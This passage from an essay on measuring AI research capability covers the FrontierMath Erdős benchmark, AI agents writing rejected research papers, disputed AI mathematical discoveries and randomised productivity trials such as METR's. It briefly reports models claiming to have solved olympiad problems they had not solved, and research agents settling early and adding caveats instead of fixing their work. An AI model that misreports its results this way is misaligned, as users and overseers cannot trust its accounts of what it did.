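A test can also use unsolved problems or a whole research project. This comes closer to what the statistician with forty open questions wants to know about a model. But these tests have no answer key, so someone has to check that each solution is correct and new, and people have made mistakes about both.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In August 2026, 652 were still open. For Epoch AI, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) turned 68 conjectures from the list into a test, *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom picked the ones he found most interesting and difficult. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

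Each model made one attempt at each conjecture and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. The harness gave the model programming tools and an offline archive of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access. An attempt ended when the checker accepted a proof, when the model had spent $300, or after 72 hours of work.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. In one of the two solutions, Astra proved that if you take any n whole numbers and add them in pairs, the number of different primes dividing the sums grows faster than the logarithm of n.

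Astra solved two conjectures and Sol solved none, which is weak evidence that Astra is better. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, one model would have solved both half the time. Astra's repeat attempts are stronger evidence. Including those, it solved one conjecture in all six attempts and the other in all four, and each success cost less than $300. A model that reliable would hardly ever fail at both, as each of the other four models did.

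The scores may understate what the models can do, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof took 18 pages. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the written proof could cite.

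### When Epoch stopped counting

Astra solved its two conjectures at costs of $218 and $247. If Epoch had ended every attempt at $200 and Astra had worked the same way, it would have scored zero like the others.

A higher spending limit would have raised Astra's score. In the same run, Astra disproved a 1931 conjecture about how tightly one can pack whole numbers if no two groups of them have the same sum. Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The disproof cost $405. Astra could spend that much only because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated the cost using Sol's, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the score.

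They then made more attempts with larger budgets and different agent settings. Over all its attempts, Astra solved five conjectures.

| Conjecture (number on Bloom's site) | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and failed every time.

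The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved conjecture. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved conjecture, although some of that money was spent solving the same conjectures again. A tester who stopped after the first run would report that Astra solves 3% of these problems, instead of the 7% it solved over all the attempts. Someone who made a single attempt, on conjecture 548, would probably have seen Astra fail.

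By 29 October the number of solved problems had risen again, to 17 of the 68, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were in a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. That is a quarter of the set in about three months. The count includes everyone's successes, and nobody knows how many attempts they made, so it isn't the success rate of any one model.

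### Two unpublished papers

Each of these conjectures came with an exact statement, but in most research someone has to decide what to test and when the evidence is good enough. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark measures how well models solve problems, not how well they find them, and that finding the right question is often harder.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested more of this work by giving an agent the central question from each of two AI papers. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not made public. One asked how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other asked how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent wrote a paper on each question, and researchers who had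 written the original papers reviewed it as they would a conference submission.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and full access to the web. They reviewed the literature, did all the engineering, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers with code to reproduce every result. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this before the runs, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

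The reviewers still rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. They complained of arbitrary choices of data and experiments, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and almost unreadable writing. The agent working on tables tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers did say the agents' first ideas were similar to their own, and each found something of minor interest in the results.

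The agents' main weakness was giving up too early, like a user who stops after three failures. They dropped good ideas after small experiments that could easily have missed a real effect. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They could also ask a copy of the model to review their drafts. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research.

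Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had already answered the question in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. But the scores weren't close to acceptance. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, they saw nearly all the same failures, so a poor harness for Opus is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

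No older model attempted these projects, so they don't measure how much models have improved. The search for a new particle, in which GPT-4o finished only five of 16 much shorter runs, is a rough comparison for the engineering, but there is no comparison for research judgment.

### How people checked the claimed discoveries

In early 2025 Demski asked whether a language model had ever produced a new insight that helped a scientific or mathematical project. The replies were few and easy to dispute. In one example, Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, had asked o1-pro how to stop immune cells from becoming exhausted inside tumours. He had already tried GPT-4o on the subject. He thought GPT-4o's ideas were mostly ones he could have had himself, and o1-pro's were far more creative. This is a rare comparison with a version of GPT-4 on a real research question, but it relies on the opinion of one expert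 who knew which model had written each answer.

By the summer of 2026 there were many more claims, and the quality of the checking varied widely. The most reliable checks are those a computer can do. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found with Claude Fable 5. The counterexample is an explicit set of formulas, so others can check it by calculation. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an early version of Astra, with proofs in Lean.

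Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that its ideas are new. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of these ten results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had said that no one had made progress on the problems' main result for at least a decade, and it later changed the wording.

The Lean proof may also differ from the written argument. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and presented it in both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

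Expert review covers far more of mathematics, but it is slow and less certain. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had once tried to disprove the unit distance conjecture, said he was impressed by the result, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI was less sure of its answers to the first ten First Proof questions. It wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without experts. After hearing from some experts, it believed that at least five of its ten proofs were likely to be right, but it no longer believed this of one that it had been confident about (Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*).

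First Proof's second round used the most careful review of any of these tests. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves and sent the 39 resulting proofs to 30 referees for double-blind review. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof received a passing grade.

Other claims had almost no checking before they were announced. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. It had actually found existing papers that solved them. Bloom explained that "open" on his website only meant that he didn't know of a solution (The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Finding the papers was useful to him but wasn't a discovery. A year later OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. It has kept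 the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it, so nobody else can judge it yet.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

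Experts have read only a small part of the collection, so three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts doesn't mean that 99.6% are correct. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The writing makes these errors harder to find. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results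 left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

The overlap with Bloom's 68 conjectures is some of the best evidence in the release. Bloom had chosen them as important and difficult before OpenAI published anything, and Epoch links to Lean proofs for the ones solved in the release. Many of the Erdős problems that models solved earlier were obscure, and Bloom says their solutions were often simple variations on well-known methods.

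### How many problems did they try?

A verified discovery shows only that a model's success rate is above zero, unless we also know how often the model failed. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not."

OpenAI said that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions from August would cost about $2,000, or $200 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried without success. If it spent $200 on each of 1,000 problems and solved ten, each solution cost $20,000.

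Some later releases did include a count:

| Test | Problems tried | Solved | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier search through formalised Erdős statements | 353 | 9 | Lean |
| Epoch's benchmark, GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | Lean |
| First Proof, second round, four AI systems | 10 | 7 | Referees |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372 groups of results | Lean for about 42% |

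We can't rank the models by these numbers because the problems differ so much in difficulty. The nine solved statements in the first row come from seven problems, only four of which the search fully settled beyond dispute.

The figure of 4,000 comes from International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is only a rough success rate because one group may cover several problems, some results are partial, and OpenAI published only what it considered significant. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model made up some of the questions, since they are oddly specific. A model that chooses its own questions could end up with more that it can answer. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve.

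A company can announce impressive results from a model that disappoints its users. Suppose a model solves one open problem in a thousand. A company that tries it on 4,000 problems will solve four on average and has a 98% chance of solving at least one. A researcher who tries it on three of her own problems has a 99.7% chance of seeing it fail on all three.

### Would GPT-4 have failed?

The idea that GPT-4 could never have made these discoveries is an assumption, though people often use it to argue that the discoveries prove a leap since then. Epoch did not report testing GPT-4, and OpenAI had switched off the March 2023 version about five months before Bloom's conjectures became a benchmark.

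One argument for the assumption is that thousands of researchers used GPT-4 for years, and we would have heard if it had solved important open problems. This is reasonable, but it requires that people made serious attempts and would have recognised a success. Suppose users made 20,000 attempts at open problems with GPT-4, and one in 5,000 gave a correct solution. That would be four solutions on average, each hidden among thousands of plausible wrong ones. If users recognised a correct solution only 10% of the time, the chance that nobody ever heard of one would be 67%. If Lean had checked every attempt, it would be only 2%.

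Attempts with GPT-4 also involved far less work than later ones. A GPT-4 user typically got a reply within about a minute and had room for about 19 pages of text. Astra's successful attempts at the Erdős problems took between five and 84 hours. OpenAI's average result in October used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and the company says it spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that include Navier–Stokes (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

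A result from 2023, the year GPT-4 was released, suggests that effort on this scale could have made a difference. Google DeepMind's FunSearch had a language model write millions of short programs, and a computer scored each one and kept the best for the model to build on. A few of the programs produced a record-sized cap set, a collection of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. So a language model from that time could contribute to a new mathematical result, given an automatic check and enough attempts. But most open problems require a general proof, which is harder for a program to score.

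The harness is unlikely to explain most of the difference on Bloom's conjectures. Sol, GPT-5.5 and the two Claude models had the same tools and $300 budget as Astra but solved none of them. On a different set of open conjectures, a basic agent was as accurate as one with the more elaborate agent software and the archive of papers. METR measured a time horizon of only 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, even with a harness and tools.

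Tests on school mathematics suggest that GPT-4 was a long way from being able to solve research problems. In 2023 OpenAI's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American university admissions test, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. Testers gave the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad to six newer models, including o1-pro, within hours of the competition. All six claimed to have solved the problems, but none scored above 5%, according to Marcus's *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*.

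Better elicitation can raise such scores a lot. A different prompt appears to have lifted xAI's Grok 4 from 12% to 21% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lin Yang, a professor at UCLA, claimed that prompting and a harness alone brought Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to about 83% (Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*). But both models are much newer than GPT-4, and a harness that lets a model check and revise its work helps only if the model can detect its own mistakes.

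GPT-4 would therefore almost certainly have scored zero on Bloom's conjectures, even with Epoch's harness and budget. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero too, so comparing the two on this benchmark would show no progress in more than three years. A few weeks later, Astra showed a capability that no earlier model had shown. The problems are too hard to measure most of the improvement between GPT-4 and Astra.

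## Randomised trials with people

Uplift is how much a model helps the person using it, so measuring it requires a test with people. A randomised trial can measure it because participants are assigned to tools at random. With enough participants, the groups will have about the same mix of skill, patience and enthusiasm, so a large difference in their results almost certainly comes from the tool.

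Some trials measure progress directly by giving one group an older model and another group a newer one. Most trials instead compare people who have a model with people who have none. Suppose people finish a task in 30% less time with GPT-5 than without a model. That is a small improvement over GPT-4 if GPT-4 would have cut the time by 25%, and a large one if it would have cut the time by 5%. We can't tell which from the trial, because nobody in it used GPT-4.

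### Thirteen models for translators

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two large trials that assign people to models of different strength. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali recruited 300 professional translators who work from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without a model, to measure their skill, and then five more with one of 13 language models or, in the control group, with none. Each text took about ten minutes. Translators earned $10 for the whole set, plus $2 for each translation whose average score from three experienced graders was at least 6 out of 7.

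Translators without a model took 601 seconds per text, and those with any model took 414, or 31% less. Merali ranked the models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the time by 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points.

Merali later estimated that training compute for the models in his second trial grew about sixfold a year. At that rate, a 12.3% saving per tenfold increase in compute comes to about 10% a year, though he didn't express the saving as a yearly gain.

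The slower translators gained more from stronger models. Those who took longer than the median on the first text saved 21% of their time per tenfold increase in compute, while the faster ones saved 5%. A researcher working in her own speciality is probably more like the faster translators, so she may notice less progress than the average user.

### Faster work, but no better

Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers for a second paper with the main title *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included testing a statistical hypothesis, comparing suppliers' contracts and making presentation slides. Participants earned $15 per task, or $30 if an experienced grader gave the result at least 5 out of 7. They were again randomly assigned one of 13 models or none.

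Users took about 8% less time for each year later that their model was released. The saving was 10.7% a year on analysis and writing. It was 4.8% on tasks that required other programs, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, but that result could easily be due to chance. Participants used the models through a chat window with few tools, so the trial leaves out most of what harnesses have added since GPT-4. Merali says the trial may underestimate current models for this reason.

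The 8% may also be too high. Merali measured each model's release date in months since November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and assigned zero months to people without a model. If the calculation treats those people like everyone else, part of the 8% reflects the benefit of having any model. Even if all 13 models were equally good, a line from the people without a model to the people with one would still slope downwards.

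If we accept the figure, progress over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would cut a 26-minute task by 18%, to about 21 minutes. METR's time horizon grew 61-fold over the same period. Both results can be right, because METR measures which tasks a model can complete by itself, while Merali's participants still had to read the instructions, decide what to ask and check the reply, and a better model does little to shorten those steps.

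Merali also graded answers that the models wrote on their own. On analysis and writing tasks, people working alone averaged 3.5 out of 7. The weaker models scored about the same, while the strongest scored between 5 and 6. People who used a model averaged about 4.3 whichever one they used, so they improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

Merali suggests that people can improve only work that is slightly better than their own. Participants may also have settled for an answer that seemed good enough, but handing in the strong model's draft unchanged would have been quicker and earned more bonuses. It seems more likely that they didn't recognise how good the draft was. The translators' grades did rise with stronger models, so this doesn't happen on every kind of task.

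Testing these models alone would therefore show a large improvement in quality, while testing people using them would show none. For researchers, the size of this gap depends on how well they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Specialists probably spoil fewer good drafts than Merali's participants did, but a proof is much harder to check than a business report.

### Old habits with a new model

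Users can also miss part of an improvement because they ask for help in a way that suited an older model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured the size of this part using DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, two OpenAI models that generate pictures from written descriptions.

Each participant saw a target picture and had 25 minutes to reproduce it as closely as possible by writing descriptions, or prompts, and had to submit at least ten. Everyone who finished earned $4, and the best fifth earned another $8. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model, and participants didn't know which one they had. A separate neural network scored how similar each picture was to the target. Since the same prompt can produce different pictures, the researchers generated ten for each prompt and averaged the scores.

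The minimum of ten prompts mattered because it kept people from stopping after a few bad pictures. Jahani and colleagues counted only each person's first ten prompts, so persistent users didn't carry extra weight. They excluded people who submitted fewer than ten prompts, kept repeating the same one or skipped the final survey. These exclusions removed only 166 of the 2,059 people who took part, or 8%, so any selection effect should be small.

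DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and this difference grew over the ten attempts. To find out how much the longer prompts contributed, the researchers reran each group's prompts on both models. The table shows the average gain over people who used DALL-E 2 with their own prompts.

| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
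|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

Switching to the new model while keeping the old prompts produced 51% of the total gain. The rest appeared only when people wrote prompts for the new model. The new prompts changed the old model's results by only 0.0020, which could easily be due to chance.

This makes it hard to say how much of the gain is due to the model. Changing the model accounts for half of the gain if we do it before changing the prompts, but nearly all of it if we do it afterwards. In the earlier invented example, the order didn't matter because organised notes tripled the success rate of both models. In this trial, the better prompts helped little without the better model. Demski similarly said that his way of working from notes hadn't worked as well with smaller Claude models.

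Suppose a newer language model succeeds on 20% of a researcher's problems once she has learned to use it, compared with 5% for the baseline model. If she tries it with her old habits and gets only half of the gain, her success rate is 12.5%, and the chance that her first three attempts all fail is 67% instead of 51%. A 12.5% success rate is exactly the threshold of usefulness in the earlier example, so the model would save her no time. She could test the model fairly, conclude that it isn't worth her time, and be wrong about how much it would help her a month later.

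The figure of one half comes from one upgrade of one kind of model, so it only illustrates how large the effect could be for research. Jahani's participants could also compare each picture with the target immediately, which made it easy to learn what worked. A mathematician who needs an afternoon to find the mistake in a proof learns much less from ten attempts.

The people who did worst gained most from the better model itself, as the slower translators had. Changing prompts helped people at all levels about equally. None of the participants was trained as an expert prompt writer.

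A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning, and this group lost 58% of the benefit of the better model. Many products put similar software between the user and the model, so a user who sees little improvement may be judging that software.

### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known trial comparing work with and without a model is METR's, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years.

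Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because every developer did tasks under both conditions, a few unusually fast developers couldn't make one condition look better. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

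When allowed to use AI, the developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in models, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The lower end is close to zero, so the trial is much better evidence against a large speed-up than for a large slowdown.

Before the trial, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had saved them 20%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had taken 80 minutes with it, but they had actually taken about 119. METR also gave the details of the trial to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, who predicted average savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

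The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time taken. Their predicted and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6, whether or not they could use AI.

One likely reason METR's developers still believed AI had sped them up is that none of them did the same task both with and without it, so nothing directly contradicted their expectations. The volunteers who lost confidence in forecasting algorithms, by contrast, had seen each forecast next to the true result. Some developers also said that AI made the work less tiring, and they could easily have mistaken that for working faster.

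Screen recordings suggest that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

METR measured time because counts of output can be misleading. METR researcher Kwa (2026) reports that the ten developers who completed both kinds of task added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. Counting lines would therefore have shown a gain from AI, even though the same work took longer with it.

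These results don't show that AI slowed down developers in general. Becker and colleagues expect that people starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code could have been much faster with it. The developers in the trial lost more time on the tasks they knew best, and said the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. A researcher working on her own problem is in a similar position, so this trial is more relevant to her than one with beginners doing exercises.

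But the trial doesn't measure progress since GPT-4. GPT-4 might have slowed these developers by 50%, compared with 19% for Claude 3.7, or it might have made no difference because they would hardly have used it.

The large gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is also a reason to be careful with surveys. METR knows of no other study that collected both survey answers and measured times from the same people. Subtracting the 40-percentage-point gap from the threefold speed-up that METR's 2026 respondents reported is not a valid correction, because people may misjudge newer tools by a different amount. If people misjudged old and new models equally, their reports could still give a fair idea of the change, but nobody has tested that.

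### When enthusiasts won't work without AI

METR started a similar trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust its results. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the earlier trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature.

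| Group | Developers | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Two trials that each compare AI with no AI can be used together to estimate progress. With AI, the returning developers took 0.82 times as long as without it, compared with 1.19 times for everyone in the earlier trial. The ratio is 0.82 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 0.69, so the time taken with AI, relative to the time without it, fell by about 31% in less than a year. If we treat the two results as independent, the uncertainty range for that fall is about 5% to 50%. Even this range assumes that similar people brought similar tasks to both trials, and METR has good evidence that they didn't.

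According to METR (2026), more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

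Suppose, for example, that a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves five minutes on 60 of them and 50 minutes on the other 40, for an average saving of 23%. If she keeps half of those 40 tasks out of the trial, it measures a saving of 16%. If she keeps all 40 out, it measures 5%. Now suppose a better model saves 80 minutes on each of those 40 tasks instead of 50. The true average saving rises to 35%, but a trial that includes none of them still measures 5%, so it doesn't detect the improvement.

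Sceptics who give up on a model early and enthusiasts who won't stop using one both leave gaps in the evidence, and either gap can make models look less useful than they are. Randomisation doesn't fill either gap, because it balances only the people and tasks that enter the trial.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. METR thinks the main cause of this reluctance was that developers now expected more from AI, but the trial can't separate the two effects because the tools and the pay changed at the same time.

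Some developers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest ones, the measured average time without AI was too short, which made AI look worse than it was. Other developers said the quality of their work differed when they used AI, for example because they wrote more tests or documentation, and a comparison of times doesn't measure this.

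Recording time had become harder too. A developer might start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting, so it was unclear how many minutes each task had taken. Developers who work this way may be the ones who benefit most from agents. METR analysed its own staff's work with Claude Code and suggested that running more agents at once may have increased the time saved.

METR thinks that the results probably understate how much AI helped these developers, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. But it calls its data only very weak evidence about the size of the change.

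METR published the data, and an outside analyst used them to check how much the benefit varied. Over the whole sample, tasks took about 6% less time with AI. For the developer who benefited most, the estimated saving was 25%. On tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, the saving was 12%, and on the rest it was 5%. This difference fits METR's explanation, since developers seem to have some idea of which tasks AI will speed up, and those are the ones they would hold back.

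The analyst then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones were like those that had benefited most. This raised the estimated saving to about 20%. The figure is a rough guess, because the analyst chose assumptions to favour a large effect and tried several cut-offs before settling on one hour. The missing tasks could also be unlike any in the data. For example, if every developer had avoided tasks that took 20 hours by hand and two with AI, the data would include none of them.

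### Changing what the control group does

METR considered several ways to repair its trial, including paying more and running shorter, more intensive sessions. It also considered assigning each person to use AI on everything or on nothing, so that no one would be tempted to hold back particular tasks. But AI enthusiasts would then be even less willing to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. METR expects trials to become more expensive, because work done by hand takes longer and longer compared with work done with AI. In July 2026, Kwa wrote that developers' preference for AI had made such a trial impossible.

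Kwa estimated uplift without a trial, using Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers had spent half of their time on code and that AI didn't help with the other half. A standard economic formula gives a total gain of √8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa's central estimate from METR's early trial, which is uncertain, is that AI-written code is 1.83 times as long for the same function. If so, the true increase in code is only 4.4 times and the total gain is about 2.1 times. Kwa's best guess is around 2.5, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His estimate also assumes that researchers spent the extra effort on useful code.

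METR has since piloted a trial in which nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run as fast as possible.

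People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. METR describes this as a 1.8-fold speed-up (8 ÷ 4.4). The ratio compares working time, not how fast the two groups' scripts ran at the end. Improvements to a program usually get harder to find, so a group that is hours ahead may have scripts that run only slightly faster.

This trial comes closer than any other here to the comparison researchers argue about. It compares an older and a newer model on a task from real AI research, and participants can't choose easier or harder problems. Giving the control group a good model also removes an enthusiast's main reason for refusing to take part. The speed-up of 1.8 times is far larger than we would expect from Merali's 8% a year, given that the two models were released less than half a year apart. An eight-hour programming task leaves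 much more for a model to do than a 26-minute business task in a chat window.

The time limit counts only active human work. If Fable 5 can work for longer without help, its users would look faster on this measure even if they waited just as long for the finished script. That would still be a gain for a researcher with other things to do.

The task is also only partly research-style. Nobody knows in advance how fast the script can be, but anyone can run it to see whether a change helped. The statistician who wants to know whether her error rate holds for dependent data has no such test, and neither do Wentworth and Lorell when they look for a new definition. In their experience, models had improved most at coding, so a trial using their theoretical questions might well find a smaller difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.6.

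## How to run a controlled comparison

METR's pilot asked every participant to speed up the same script. A comparison on researchers' own problems needs more precautions, because the problems differ from person to person, only specialists can check the answers, and many researchers already have an opinion about the models. OpenAI has retired the original GPT-4, so suppose a tester compares a current model with GPT-4o instead. She recruits 15 researchers, who each supply ten problems.

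### Collecting the problems first

Each researcher writes down her problems before anyone sees a model's answers. Otherwise she could drop a problem because a model had failed on it, or reword it until a model succeeded. She could still submit only problems she thinks suit language models. To make this harder, the tester can ask for 20 problems and draw ten at random. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) similarly samples mathematical conjectures at random from recent papers. Recent problems are also less likely to have answers in the training data.

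Each problem comes with a packet of notes containing the definitions, the relevant known results and what the researcher has already tried. Both models get the same packet, so neither benefits from notes written after the other failed. The packet must fit in GPT-4o's 128,000-token context window.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to prepare problems. The team asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system, except through a service that kept no data. Contributors also registered a statement in advance about how new their argument was and how hard the problem had been. One pair had needed several days and another four or five months. A tester can use estimates like these to check afterwards whether the newer model gained mainly on the quicker problems.

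The tester shouldn't copy First Proof's screening, though. Before the test, contributors tried their problems on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and none of these models solved any of the ten problems the organisers kept. Problems that Opus 4.7 has already failed make a hard test, but they can't fairly measure how much a later model improves on it. Screening problems with GPT-4o would push GPT-4o's score towards zero in the same way.

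The researcher also has to decide whether to accept unsolved problems, which are more realistic but harder to grade. First Proof avoided them by asking for problems with a known proof of at most eight pages. She can include both kinds and report the results separately.

### Running the attempts

For each researcher, a random draw assigns five problems to GPT-4o and five to the newer model. The problems assigned to each model form one arm of the trial. Because each researcher has a separate draw, someone with unusually hard problems or unusually good prompts affects both arms about equally.

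Researchers use both models through one interface that hides the model's name. The tester gives both models the same tools and instructions and fixes the exact version of each for the whole trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes these precautions among its 33 recommendations, although nobody has yet tested whether following all 33 improves research.

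Hiding the models' names may not stop users from telling them apart, because GPT-4o replies in seconds and a reasoning model may take many minutes. The interface can make users wait the same length of time for every reply, while the tester records the true times separately.

Medical trials show why it is worth hiding from users which model they have. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, which found that when participants know which group they are in, those in the control group drop out significantly more often than those in the treatment group. A researcher who knows she has GPT-4o may likewise give up sooner. She may also try the problem on a newer model in another window, so the tester should ask after each problem whether she used outside help.

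The tester sets a minimum number of attempts per problem, such as three, and every researcher completes them even if the first two go badly. This prevents the bias that comes from quitting early. Researchers may continue after the third attempt, but the main analysis uses only the first three.

The limit on attempts also has to apply to the tester. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* states that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment. This is a sensible way to look for proofs, but if a tester did it for only one of two models, that model would get credit for the tester's skill in choosing.

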